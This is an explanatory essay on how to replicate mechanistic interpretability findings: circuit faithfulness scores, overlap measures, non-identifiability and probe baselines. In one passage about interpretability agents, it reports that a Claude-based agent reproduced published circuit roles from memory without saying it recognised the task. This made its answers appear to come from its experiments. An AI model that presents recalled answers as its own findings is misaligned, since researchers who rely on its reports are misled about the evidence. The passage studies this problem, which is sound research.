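Researchers can test a steering vector across models by measuring the same behaviour in each one and averaging the results, but to test a circuit they first have to decide what would count as finding it in another model.

In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a researcher who finds two heads in the smallest Pythia model that link adjectives to their nouns, and reports them as heads 1 and 2 of layer 4. There is no reason to expect heads with the same numbers to do this after retraining, because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily. With four heads per layer, if two heads in layer 4 did this again, they would be heads 1 and 2 by chance one time in six.

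Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five respects in which a mechanism might correspond across models:

| Axis | What the claim would be |
|---|---|
| Functional | Some heads in the other model do the same job |
| Positional | They sit in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Developmental | They appear at a similar point in training |
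| Relational | They connect to the same kinds of components |
| Configurational | Their weights occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights |

Trott considers only the functional axis strictly necessary for calling two circuits the same. The other axes add confidence and help describe how models differ. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and help predict whatever followed it. They match across models on every axis except the configurational one, which Trott believes nobody has tested.

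Trott then tested two of the axes on a very simple mechanism, heads that attend to the immediately preceding token (a token is a word or piece of a word). The study used nine training runs at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and 16 checkpoints from each run. Every model read sentences from ten English stories. If A(i, j) is the share of its attention that a head directs from token i to token j, the head's score on a sentence of n tokens is

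R = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ A(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n

The timing was very consistent. High scores emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens, and a single curve fitted to the highest-scoring head in every model explained 95% of the variation. Trajectories correlated at 0.99 on average between runs of the same size, and at 0.95 between runs of different sizes. In larger models, scores rose slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached higher values. The heads' position was less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Across sizes, they tended to form in the middle layers, but there was little agreement beyond that.

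The correlations are less impressive than they look, since any two curves that stay flat and then rise at roughly the same time will correlate strongly. The higher peaks in larger models may also be partly an artefact, because Trott took the best head in each model, and the largest model has 384 heads while the smallest has 24. The study also didn't test the functional axis, as Trott acknowledges, because it measured where heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions. Still, it shows why a replication team needs to know which axis a claim concerns. The claim that these heads appear after about two billion tokens held up in all four model sizes, but the claim that they are in layer 3 failed even between runs of the same model.

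### The hidden moderator defence

When a finding from one model fails to replicate in another, the original team can reply that some unknown difference between the models changed the result. Psychologists call such a difference a *hidden moderator*. The team can then argue that the original claim didn't cover models like the new one, so the failure doesn't count against it.

The models always differ, so pointing that out can't by itself explain anything. As FORRT points out, one could equally say that a hidden moderator produced the effect in any original study, and nobody would take a sceptic who said only that very seriously.

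Interpretability researchers are better placed than psychologists to test whether the difference changed the result. A psychologist can't bring back the original participants as they were, but the original model usually still exists, so the second team can run its own code and prompts on it. If the team gets the 20-point shift there and nothing in the new model, the difference between the models is the likely cause. If it gets nothing in either, the explanation lies in the code, the prompts or the original study. In the first case, the original team should still say which difference between the models is responsible and predict which other models will show the effect. The explanation of Loewi's frog experiments was convincing because other physiologists could compare winter frogs with summer frogs.

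Whether the claim covered the new model depends on what the original team wrote. If the paper's title says "language models" and the effect occurs in just one model family, the claim was false, and the moderator only explains why.

Explaining a failed replication by variation between models also means giving up the evidence that the effect is positive in models generally. Suppose the original found a shift of 20 points and a precise replication in another model found zero. Under the two-level formula, these results are compatible only if the difference of 20 is no more than 1.96 × √2 × τ, so τ must be at least 7.2 points. But the average of the two models is 10 points, with a standard error of τ/√2, and for any τ of 7.2 or more that average is not significantly different from zero. The claim about the original model is unaffected, and the team may have needed only that claim.

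### Saying in advance which models a claim covers

The original team can best pre-empt the hidden moderator defence by stating in its paper, before anyone attempts a replication, which models it expects the finding to hold in. For the steering example, it might write, "We expect a shift of at least 5 points in instruction-trained models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, if the vector's length is the same fraction of the typical activation length. We make no prediction for larger models." A failure in a 7-billion-parameter model would then count against the claim, but one in a 70-billion-parameter model would not.

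Without such a statement, people can interpret the same failed replication in opposite ways. FORRT distinguishes a phenomenon-oriented view, which assumes that a finding generalizes as little as possible, so that only a very similar study can cast doubt on the original, from a theory-oriented view, which assumes that it generalizes as far as possible, so that any failure casts doubt on the theory. Researchers may be tempted to take the theory-oriented view when they write the abstract and the phenomenon-oriented view when a replication fails.

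A team could protect itself by making claims only about the model it studied, which is legitimate if that model matters in its own right. For someone who wants to know whether one widely used assistant has a particular mechanism, that model is the whole population, τ drops out of the calculation, and thousands of prompts are the right sample. But most papers about GPT-2 are presumably not read out of interest in GPT-2 itself, and readers can discount one that claims nothing about other models. Trott discusses a related objection, that researchers won't need to generalize because automated tools will soon let them analyse each new model from scratch, and replies that they would still need a theory of which models are alike, if only to make sense of all the results.

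A stated range also lets the second team list the available models within it and pick some at random before running anything, which prevents either team from choosing convenient ones. The second team should avoid filling the sample with closely related models, because five models that share most of their training data are not five independent observations.

### Scoring a finding across many models

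When a replication covers more than a few models, the distribution of effects matters more than whether it succeeds or fails in each one. Suppose researchers repeat the steering experiment in ten models and find shifts of 31, 24, 20, 17, 14, 12, 9, 6, 2 and −5 points, each with a standard error of 3 points.

The simplest summary is the share of models with the predicted sign, here nine out of ten. If each direction were equally likely in each model, nine or more would have the predicted sign only about 1% of the time. Noise will give some estimates the wrong sign, so FORRT's list of measures includes one that estimates the share of *true* effects with the original's sign. If the effects are normally distributed, that share is about 90% here. Researchers can also count the models whose shift exceeds a minimum. Here, eight of the ten exceed 5 points.

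The average shift is 13 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.4 to 20.6. The 95% prediction interval for the shift in an eleventh model is wider, from −12 to 38. We can therefore be fairly confident that such vectors tend to work, but not that one will work in a new model.

The spread itself is called *heterogeneity*. The ten shifts have a standard deviation of 10.7, and removing the part due to sampling error leaves an estimate for τ of √(10.7² − 3²) = 10.2 points. Many meta-analyses instead report I², the proportion of the variation between results that reflects real differences:

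I² = τ²/(τ² + SE²)

Here I² is 92%, but it would also be 92% if τ were only 1 point and the standard error 0.3, even though the models would then be practically identical. Adding prompts pushes I² toward its maximum, just as it makes small differences statistically significant. Interpretability researchers should therefore report τ in the units of the effect, so that readers can compare it with the average effect and the smallest effect that matters.

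Another measure on FORRT's list tests whether the original result is consistent with the replications. It gives the probability that a study drawn from the same distribution would fall at least as far from the replications' average as the original did. For an original shift of 20 points, this probability is about 52%, so the original was not unusual. Like the prediction interval, this measure becomes lenient when τ is large. With τ at 10, even an original shift of 30 points would have passed.

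There is no convention for what share of models is enough, so it depends on how the claim is worded. "Works in most models" requires a share above half, and nine out of ten supports that because the one-sided 95% lower limit is 61%. "Works in all models of this kind" is false if a repeat confirms the result in the one model that moved by −5 points. Few interpretability studies cover enough models to distinguish these claims, though one steering study, discussed below, covers 36.

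## Circuit claims: faithfulness scores and sameness of circuits

Someone who publishes a circuit makes two claims that a second team can check separately. The first is that the circuit's components, running on their own, behave much like the full model. The second team can check this by measuring the published circuit's faithfulness score again. The second claim, often left implicit, is that these are the right components, so a new team searching from scratch would find them too. A circuit can easily get the same score again even though a new search finds different components.

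### What a faithfulness score measures

Researchers run a circuit on its own by ablating everything outside it. Its *faithfulness* is how closely the result matches the full model's behaviour on the task. A common score is

faithfulness = (F(circuit) − F(fully ablated)) / (F(full model) − F(fully ablated))

where F is again a measure of behaviour. Suppose F is the amount by which the logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John". If F is 3.5 in the full model, 3.0 in the circuit and 0.5 in a model with every component ablated, the circuit scores 2.5/3.0, or 0.83. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than an empty one, and a score of 1 means that it matches the full model on average. Scores above 1 are possible, because some components of the full model work against the correct answer and the circuit may leave them out.

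Some papers omit the baseline and divide the circuit's F by the full model's, which gives 3.0/3.5, or 0.86, in this example. The two versions of the score can differ by much more than they do here. If the fully ablated model had an F of 2.5, the simple ratio would still be 0.86, but the normalized score would fall to 0.5. A second team needs to know which version the first team used before comparing scores.

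### One circuit, many scores

The usual test case is the John-and-Mary circuit in GPT-2 small. Researchers call the task *indirect object identification*, or IOI. The team that found the circuit reported a score of 87%, using the simple ratio. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the same circuit in several other ways, all of which a reasonable researcher might have chosen:

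| Change to the measurement | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate the connections outside the circuit instead of whole components | Much higher, with a median well over 100% at the circuit's own text positions |
| Replace activations with those from one other prompt instead of an average over prompts | Lower |
| Ablate at every position in the text, ignoring the positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
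| Use more prompts to compute the average that replaces the activations | Higher |
| Compute the ratio for each prompt and then average, instead of averaging first | Much higher |

Two prompts can show the effect of the last change. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 on one prompt and by 0.5 on the other, and the circuit's margins are 3 and 1. Averaging the margins before dividing gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Prompts on which the full model's margin is close to zero can dominate the second calculation, and some of the ratios that Miller and colleagues found were tens of thousands of percent.

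Scores can also average near 100% despite large errors in both directions. For individual prompts, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the inputs on which three published circuits did worst, and found that the IOI circuit and one other failed to behave like the full model even on ordinary prompts from the original task.

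Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. They demonstrate this on a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its mechanism is known. The model computes what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero destroys the information, but replacing its value with the one from another input changes nothing. The connection therefore belongs to the correct circuit under zero ablation but not under replacement. Earlier researchers had tested three circuit-finding algorithms on this model and concluded that none fully recovered the right circuit. They had searched using replacement values but compared the results with the circuit that is correct under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used replacement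 values for both, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

Similarly, for IOI, ablating to zero tests a circuit that has to include whatever makes GPT-2 output a name at all. Ablating to an average over similar sentences keeps that information and tests only how the model picks the name. If one team gets 87% with averages and a second gets 60% with zeros, the second team hasn't failed to replicate the score, because it measured something different. Under the SCORE project's classification, it ran a robustness test, and both numbers are worth reporting.

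The problem persisted after 2024. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested one set of connections in each of five Pythia models in two ways. When they kept only those connections, accuracy on a copying task ranged from 0.12 to 0.62. When they also kept every other outgoing connection of the same components, as they say most circuit studies do, accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 0.99. The difference was 0.85 in the largest model. Testing individual connections gave the lower result here but the higher one for the IOI circuit, so adding or subtracting a standard amount cannot correct for the choice of test.

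### Tests of six published circuits

A faithfulness score has no natural pass mark. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tried to supply one by writing down what an ideal circuit would do and testing six circuits against it. Two came from compiled transformers, so the researchers knew the true circuits. The others were the IOI circuit, a circuit for choosing a year later than a given one ("greater-than"), a circuit for completing documentation in Python code ("docstring") and an induction circuit, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. There were three tests:

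- *Equivalence.* On a random prompt, the circuit should outscore the full model about as often as the reverse, between 40% and 60% of the time.
- *Independence.* After researchers remove the circuit, the rest of the network's scores should have no statistical relation to the full model's scores.
- *Minimality.* Removing any one of the circuit's connections should matter more than removing a connection that researchers had added at random.

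| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The induction and docstring circuits, which did better, came from toy transformers. The IOI and greater-than circuits, both from GPT-2 small, failed everything.

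These failures are weaker evidence against the circuits than they seem, because the equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the full model but ignores by how much. A circuit that scored slightly below the full model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored far above it on half the prompts and far below it on the rest would pass. The passes are also weaker evidence than they seem. In all three tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit meets the ideal, so a circuit can pass just because the set of prompts is small, unlike in the two one-sided tests procedure. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their first two tests miss a real flaw.

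The circuits did better in Shi and colleagues' comparisons with random circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model, and the other two beat random circuits containing 30%. (These random circuits serve the same purpose as the random networks used as computational nulls.) But Shi and colleagues could also delete about half the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, without making either less faithful. So a published circuit can score well and still contain many unnecessary connections, which matters when someone uses it as the standard for a new search.

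### Measuring whether two circuits are the same

To compare circuits from two searches, researchers usually compute the *Jaccard overlap*. If A and B are the two sets of connections,

J = (number of connections in both A and B) / (number in A or B or both)

Two circuits of 200 connections each that share 100 have an overlap of only 100/300, or 0.33, even though half of each circuit is shared. In general, two circuits of equal size with an overlap of J share a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of their connections.

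Chance overlap depends on the size of the circuits. Two random sets of k connections from a network with N have an expected overlap of roughly

k / (2N − k)

An overlap of 0.2 between two circuits could be strong evidence of agreement or almost none, depending on the circuits' size and whether one counts connections or heads. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, counting the three inputs of each attention head separately. Two random circuits of 200 connections would overlap by about 0.003, and two of 10,000 by about 0.18. Two random sets of 26 of the model's 144 heads would overlap by about 0.10.

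A difference in size between two circuits also limits how high their overlap can be. If one circuit has 100 connections and the other has 1,000, the overlap can't exceed 0.1, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. A team that rediscovered only the useful half of the greater-than circuit would get 0.5, even though its circuit would be better.

### How much circuits vary when the prompts change

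Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like an average, and ask how much it would change with a different sample. The methods they study score each connection on each prompt, based on how much the output would change if that connection were patched. The methods then average these scores over prompts and keep the connections with the highest averages.

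Each step introduces variation. When Méloux and colleagues measured effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With a common fast approximation, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but a small change in a connection's average can still move it across the cut-off, adding it to the circuit or removing it.

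They searched for circuits for three tasks (IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement) in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They varied the data in three ways, the first of which was the bootstrap, or resampling the original dataset with replacement. The error in the last column is the share of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's.

| What changed | Average overlap | Connections shared, if sizes are equal | Average error |
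|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 72% | 44% |
| New prompts from the same source | 0.790 | 88% | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 89% | 15% |

Oddly, resampling the old prompts changes the circuits more than using new ones does. This is probably partly because a bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the original prompts, so it contains less information than a fresh dataset of the same size. The rows also aren't fully comparable, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the verb prompts.

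Changing the method had larger effects. For greater-than in the instruction-trained Llama, changing both how scores were combined across prompts and what replaced the ablated activations produced a circuit whose overlap with the most typical one was 0.086. The two circuits had 10 and 28 connections, so they shared only three. For IOI in the same model, one pair of methods produced circuits that shared a single connection.

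However, the IOI circuits in that model disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts. One could reasonably say that they weren't circuits for the task, and that a failed search should be expected to give unstable results. The two greater-than circuits are harder to dismiss, because both had errors of about 20%.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. For circuits of equal size, that means sharing 89% of their connections. They stress that the number is tentative. The threshold would be demanding, since the average in their own experiments was 0.561. A circuit containing the whole model would have a perfect overlap of 1, so anyone who uses the threshold should also report the circuit's size and faithfulness. Stability can't show that a circuit is right, because a method that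 makes the same mistake on every sample will also meet the threshold.

### What happens when analysts choose differently

Two teams studying the same behaviour will usually differ in more than their prompts. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked what would happen if many competent analysts each searched for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small with the same software but different settings. Mahale fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the main run of the August 2026 study. He crossed the options for choices such as the search method, type of ablation, performance measure and circuit-size threshold, taking every option from a published implementation.

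This gave 18,480 combinations. One of the seven search methods crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the rule for inclusion, so 7,561 produced a result. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. The main version of the statement covered whether the behaviour lay mostly in the early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed.

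If nᵢ combinations lead to statement i, and N is the total number, the probability that two analysts file different statements is

1 − Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

This came to 73.2%, where the maximum for the nine statements that occurred was about 89%. The most common statement, from 41.1% of combinations, was that the behaviour lay in early layers and was distributed. The next most common, from 28.5%, was that it lay in late layers and was sparse. The median overlap between pairs of circuits was only 4%.

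Both headline numbers depend heavily on circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. Based on Mahale's counts for each size, the larger circuit was at least 25 times as big as the smaller in about 47% of pairs, and that size difference alone limits their overlap to at most 4%. The two most common statements may also conflict less than they appear to. A circuit of ten connections could be the last few steps of a mechanism that starts in the early layers, and a larger circuit would include those earlier steps.

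Mahale acknowledges this problem, which also distorted the comparison with random circuits. With all sizes together, statements from random circuits differed in only 67.7% of pairs, so the real circuits seemed less consistent than random ones. But a large random circuit touches every component in the model and always leads to the same statement. Among circuits of the same size, the real ones led to different statements in 27.5% of pairs and the random ones in 42.3%. At the two largest sizes, the real circuits all led to the same statement too. Without those sizes, the rates are about 45% for real circuits and 70% for random ones. So the searches do find something, but two analysts who agree on a circuit's size would still often disagree about where in the model it lies.

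The results cover one model and one task. Mahale had planned a second study on Pythia-160M, with criteria for what would count as replication, but had not run it when the paper appeared. The number of discarded combinations also varied greatly between performance measures. Under one measure, only 13 of 3,960 combinations failed to produce a circuit, while under another, 3,083 failed, so more than half of the surviving results come from the first measure. Every individual setting came from published work, but an expert would not necessarily defend every combination, and a different grid would give a different percentage.

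Still, no single choice explains all of the disagreement. Fixing the measure of performance, the most influential choice, reduced the rate from 73.2% to 59.4%. Fixing which prompts the analysts sampled reduced it by only 0.1 points, perhaps because the statements are too coarse to reflect the loss of a few connections. A second team that collected new prompts and copied every other setting would have missed nearly all of this variation.

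### Several circuits can all be right

Better methods may not make the searches converge. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) argues that there may be no single answer to converge on. This is the non-identifiability problem again, and the paper examines whether the field's own criteria guarantee a unique explanation.

The researchers trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit in it and found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, and found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit.

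They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that behaved like its steps. Neurons counted as a match if overwriting them changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. The researchers tested two algorithms for XOR, which have different intermediate steps. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. The other checks whether only the first is 1, checks whether only the second is, and accepts either. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 different placements in the network altogether. Interventions can settle some cases, such as the OR network with two redundant nodes, but they did not single out one explanation here.

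When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number. Preferring the simplest circuit still didn't leave a single explanation, and it's hard to see why an explanation should be false because it uses one more neuron than another.

These are toy networks, and language models may be different. Méloux and colleagues accept this but think that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale should show why. They add that for predicting or controlling a model, any explanation that works may be good enough. But the problem matters to anyone who wants to know how the model really works, as many researchers seem to, since their papers refer to "the" circuit for a task.

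If a second study finds a different circuit, that therefore counts against the claim that the first circuit is the only one, but it does not refute the claim that the first circuit is sufficient. Agreement between the studies is also ambiguous, because two teams using the same search method may find the same circuit only because the method favors it over many other valid ones.

### Are different circuits interchangeable?

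Bayat Makou and colleagues offer a more optimistic reading, that circuits that look different do the same thing. They used ACDC, an algorithm that goes through the network and deletes each connection whose removal barely changes the output. The task was to copy the word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. In each of five Pythia models, they ran ACDC three times on words from each of four frequency bands, from rare to common, and three times on a mixture, which gave 75 circuits.

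The average overlap between circuits from repeated runs on the same band ranged from 0.795 in the smallest model to 0.385 in the largest. Yet a circuit kept between 99% and 102% of its accuracy when the researchers tested it on the prompts from another run. Connections that appeared for only one band helped almost as much on the other bands.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorized table after another. In these models, the circuits for the two rules had an overlap of only 0.21, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

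Mahale put the idea to a different test, by checking whether pairs of IOI circuits got the same prompts right. They agreed on 60% of prompts. But two circuits that are each right most of the time will often agree by luck, and *Cohen's kappa* corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa was 0.015, so knowing which prompts one circuit got right barely helped predict which ones the other got right. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

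That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. At the smallest sizes, which include the largest group of circuits, accuracy was only 51%, about the same as guessing between the two names. Two circuits that guess will have a kappa near zero whatever their mechanisms. The most accurate circuits were right about 95% of the time, but each is a damaged copy of the same model, so unrelated mistakes on the last 5% of prompts may come from the damage rather than from different mechanisms.

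The same correction weakens the case for interchangeability. In the four larger Pythia models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of prompts. But these circuits were typically right 86–96% of the time, so they would agree on about 76–92% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated. The transfer test shows only that each circuit works on new prompts, and all 85 of the XOR circuits would pass it. The two-rule experiment shows that the method can distinguish circuits for different tasks, which is easier than distinguishing two ways of computing the same answer.

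The connections the circuits shared are better evidence. In all but the smallest model, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy. Of the connections present in all five conditions, 57–82% appeared in every repeated run, compared with about 1% of those found in only one condition. Most of the heads known for this kind of copying were also in the shared part. The repeated searches seem to have found the same core mechanism, along with different optional connections.

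That result is for one algorithm, with settings chosen to produce accurate circuits. When Bayat Makou and colleagues switched to one of the faster methods and kept the circuits the same size, accuracy in the four larger models fell to between 2% and 15%. So circuits from repeated runs of one good search may well be interchangeable, but circuits from different searches often aren't, sometimes because one of the circuits is inaccurate.

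### Published explanations as an answer key

Another way to judge a new analysis is to compare it with what experts have published. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tried this with an AI agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it the components of circuits from six published analyses and had it run experiments to work out what each component does. A second AI model then compared the agent's explanations with the published ones. The agent did fairly well, and the researchers traced some of the disagreements to faults in the published explanations.

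One paper described head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 texts and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label came from work on the IOI task and the check used general text, so the label might still hold for IOI prompts. The published description doesn't make clear whether the label was meant for IOI prompts or for text in general, and a replication team would face the same ambiguity.

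The other problem was memory, since Claude could list the heads in the IOI circuit and their roles without running any experiments. During the analysis it never mentioned recognizing the task, and it mostly avoided the original paper's terms, so the researchers would easily have missed this if they hadn't asked. For another circuit, it guessed an algorithm close to the published one. When the researchers mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones, performance dropped sharply once more than 70% were scrambled, which suggests that Claude was also using the evidence. But an answer that matches the published one doesn't show how much of it came from the experiments. Newer models have probably been trained on more circuit papers, and human replicators have usually read the original paper too.

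Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require a known correct grouping of heads. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They used this to score how coherent different groupings of heads are, on a scale from −1 to 1. The experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groupings between −0.28 and −0.18. The experts' groupings clearly capture some real similarity between heads, but a score of 0.02 is a weak basis for judging a different grouping wrong.

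### Criteria for a score, a role and a circuit

Comparing the sizes of faithfulness scores works well if the second team uses the same formula and the same ablation. On the original prompts, the scores should match almost exactly. On new prompts, an equivalence test can show whether they are close enough. Suppose the original score is 87% with a standard error of 3 points, the new one is 84% with a standard error of 2, and the teams agreed on a margin of 10 points. The 90% interval for the difference runs from −8.9 to 2.9 points, which is within the margin, so the score has replicated. The second team should also report how many individual prompts score near 100%, since two circuits can have the same average and very different spreads. Beating random circuits is too easy to be the main criterion, since all 75 of the ACDC circuits beat all 100 of the random circuits they were compared with.

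A claim about a component's role needs a prediction that could fail. "Head 6 in layer 2 is a previous-token head" becomes testable once somebody adds "in at least 80% of cases, on ordinary text". If the head attended mainly to the previous token in 42% of 150 texts, the 95% interval would run from about 34% to 50%, so that version of the claim would be false. Almost every head attends to the previous token sometimes, so a minimum-effect test suits roles better than a test against zero. The prediction should also cover an intervention, such as what the model will get wrong without the head. To replicate the claim in a different model, the second team has to look for any head that does the same job, as Trott's functional axis requires.

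The right criterion for a whole circuit depends on whether a paper claims to have found *a* circuit for the task or *the* circuit. The first claim means that these components are sufficient, which the faithfulness score tests. The second also implies that other searches will find the same circuit. Overlap is the natural measure of this, as long as researchers compare circuits of similar size and report the chance level, but average overlap doesn't show whether the circuits share a stable core. Suppose each search returns about 200 connections. If 100 of them always appear and the other 100 are a random half of 200 candidates, two searches share on average about 150 of the 250 connections they find between them, an overlap of about 0.6. The overlap is also about 0.6 if there are 267 candidates and each search picks every one of them with a probability of three-quarters, even though there is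 no stable core.

The original team can distinguish these cases by repeating its search on resampled prompts and publishing how often each connection appears. The second team then has a specific prediction to test. If 100 connections appeared in at least 95% of the original searches, a new search with the same method on similar prompts should find nearly all of them, but missing most of the other connections doesn't matter much. If a different method fails to find those 100, both teams should check whether the circuit it did find is as faithful as the original. If it is, there are at least two circuits for the task, and the original team should have called its result "a circuit" rather than "the circuit".

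## Probe claims: accuracy that repeats and meaning that may not

Circuit claims concern the components that produce a behaviour. Probe claims concern the information that a network's activations contain. To train a probe, researchers choose a layer, run a few hundred or a few thousand labelled prompts through the model, and record that layer's activations for each prompt. They then fit a classifier to the activations. A linear probe computes

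score = w · x + b

where x is the list of activations, and training sets the weights w and the offset b. A positive score means one label and a negative score the other. The researchers test the probe on prompts that they held back from training, and report its accuracy or its AUROC, for which 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

People cite high probe accuracy as evidence for three different claims. The first is that the property is *decodable*, meaning that a classifier of this type can recover it from the activations. The second is that the model represents the property in a particular *form*, such as along a single direction. The third and most ambitious is that the model *uses* the representation, so that changing it would change the output. Accuracy is direct evidence only for decodability, and even there it can mislead, because the model computes its activations from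 the prompt, whose wording may reveal the answer.

### Replicate the gain, not the accuracy

Suppose a team trains a probe to recognise harmful requests, and a second team repeats the study with new prompts. Each team also trains a classifier on only the words of the prompts.

| | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Text-only accuracy | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Gain over text | 20 points | 2 points |
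| Net share of text-only errors that the probe removes | 67% | 14% |

With 1,000 test prompts in each study, the 90% interval for the difference between the two accuracies runs from −4.3 to 0.3 points. The accuracies therefore count as alike under a 5-point margin. For the gain, the standard error depends on how often only one of the two classifiers is right. If only the probe is right on a share p of the prompts, and only the text classifier on a share q, then

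SE = √((p + q − (p − q)²)/n)

If p and q are 0.23 and 0.03 in the original and 0.06 and 0.04 in the replication, the standard errors of the gain are 1.5 points and 1.0 point, respectively. The 90% interval for the change in the gain is −20.9 to −15.1 points, so the gain has clearly not replicated.

The gain is the better measure to compare, because the original team was presumably interested in what the activations add to the words. But a gain of 2 points doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of harm. The text classifier was already right 86% of the time, which left little room for the probe to do better. The second team should test prompts whose wording is less revealing before it draws conclusions about the model.

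A probe's accuracy can also fall while its gain over a text-only classifier rises. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to recognise which capabilities a request calls for. In Llama 3.1 8B, probe accuracy fell from 94.0% on ordinary requests to 60.5% on requests with misleading wording. The best text-only classifier fell further, from 86.0% to 38.6%, so the gain rose from 8 points to 22. Someone who compared only the probe accuracies would report a failed replication, although the misleading requests provide better evidence that the probe uses information beyond the wording.

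Teams have to agree on the baseline, since a good enough text classifier could match any probe that reads only the prompt. They also have to tune the probe and the baseline equally. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, reports every probe's margin over the strongest of four baselines that don't use the activations. Kazei warns that this margin will be slightly positive even when the activations add nothing, because the probe's score is the best from 29 layers and the baseline's is the best from only four classifiers.

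### Control tasks

Earlier researchers worried more about the probe than about the prompt. A powerful classifier may learn a task from its training labels with little help from the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random one of the same 45 tags, which a probe can learn only by memorizing words. They defined

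selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, giving it a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second, 97.2% to 96.6%, but lower selectivity, 26.0 to 31.4.

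*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that these control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorize each word's tag. More recent controls target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning would rescue a direct answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing a state's position. One control shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels still scored higher, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

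A control for memorization may reveal nothing about wording. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe identified which of ten emotions a text described with 63.6% accuracy. The same probe trained on shuffled labels got 10.6%, and a word-count classifier got 54.6%. The gain is 53 points over shuffled labels but only 9 over word counts. (Random networks, discussed earlier, test for something else again, namely whether training the model contributed anything.)

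### When the words give the answer away

The organisers of the BlackboxNLP challenge list textual leakage in linear probes among the concerns that prompted it. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows how serious this leakage can be. Its probes separated malicious prompts from harmless ones with more than 98% accuracy on held-out prompts from the training datasets. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases reached 84–100%, usually more than 95%.

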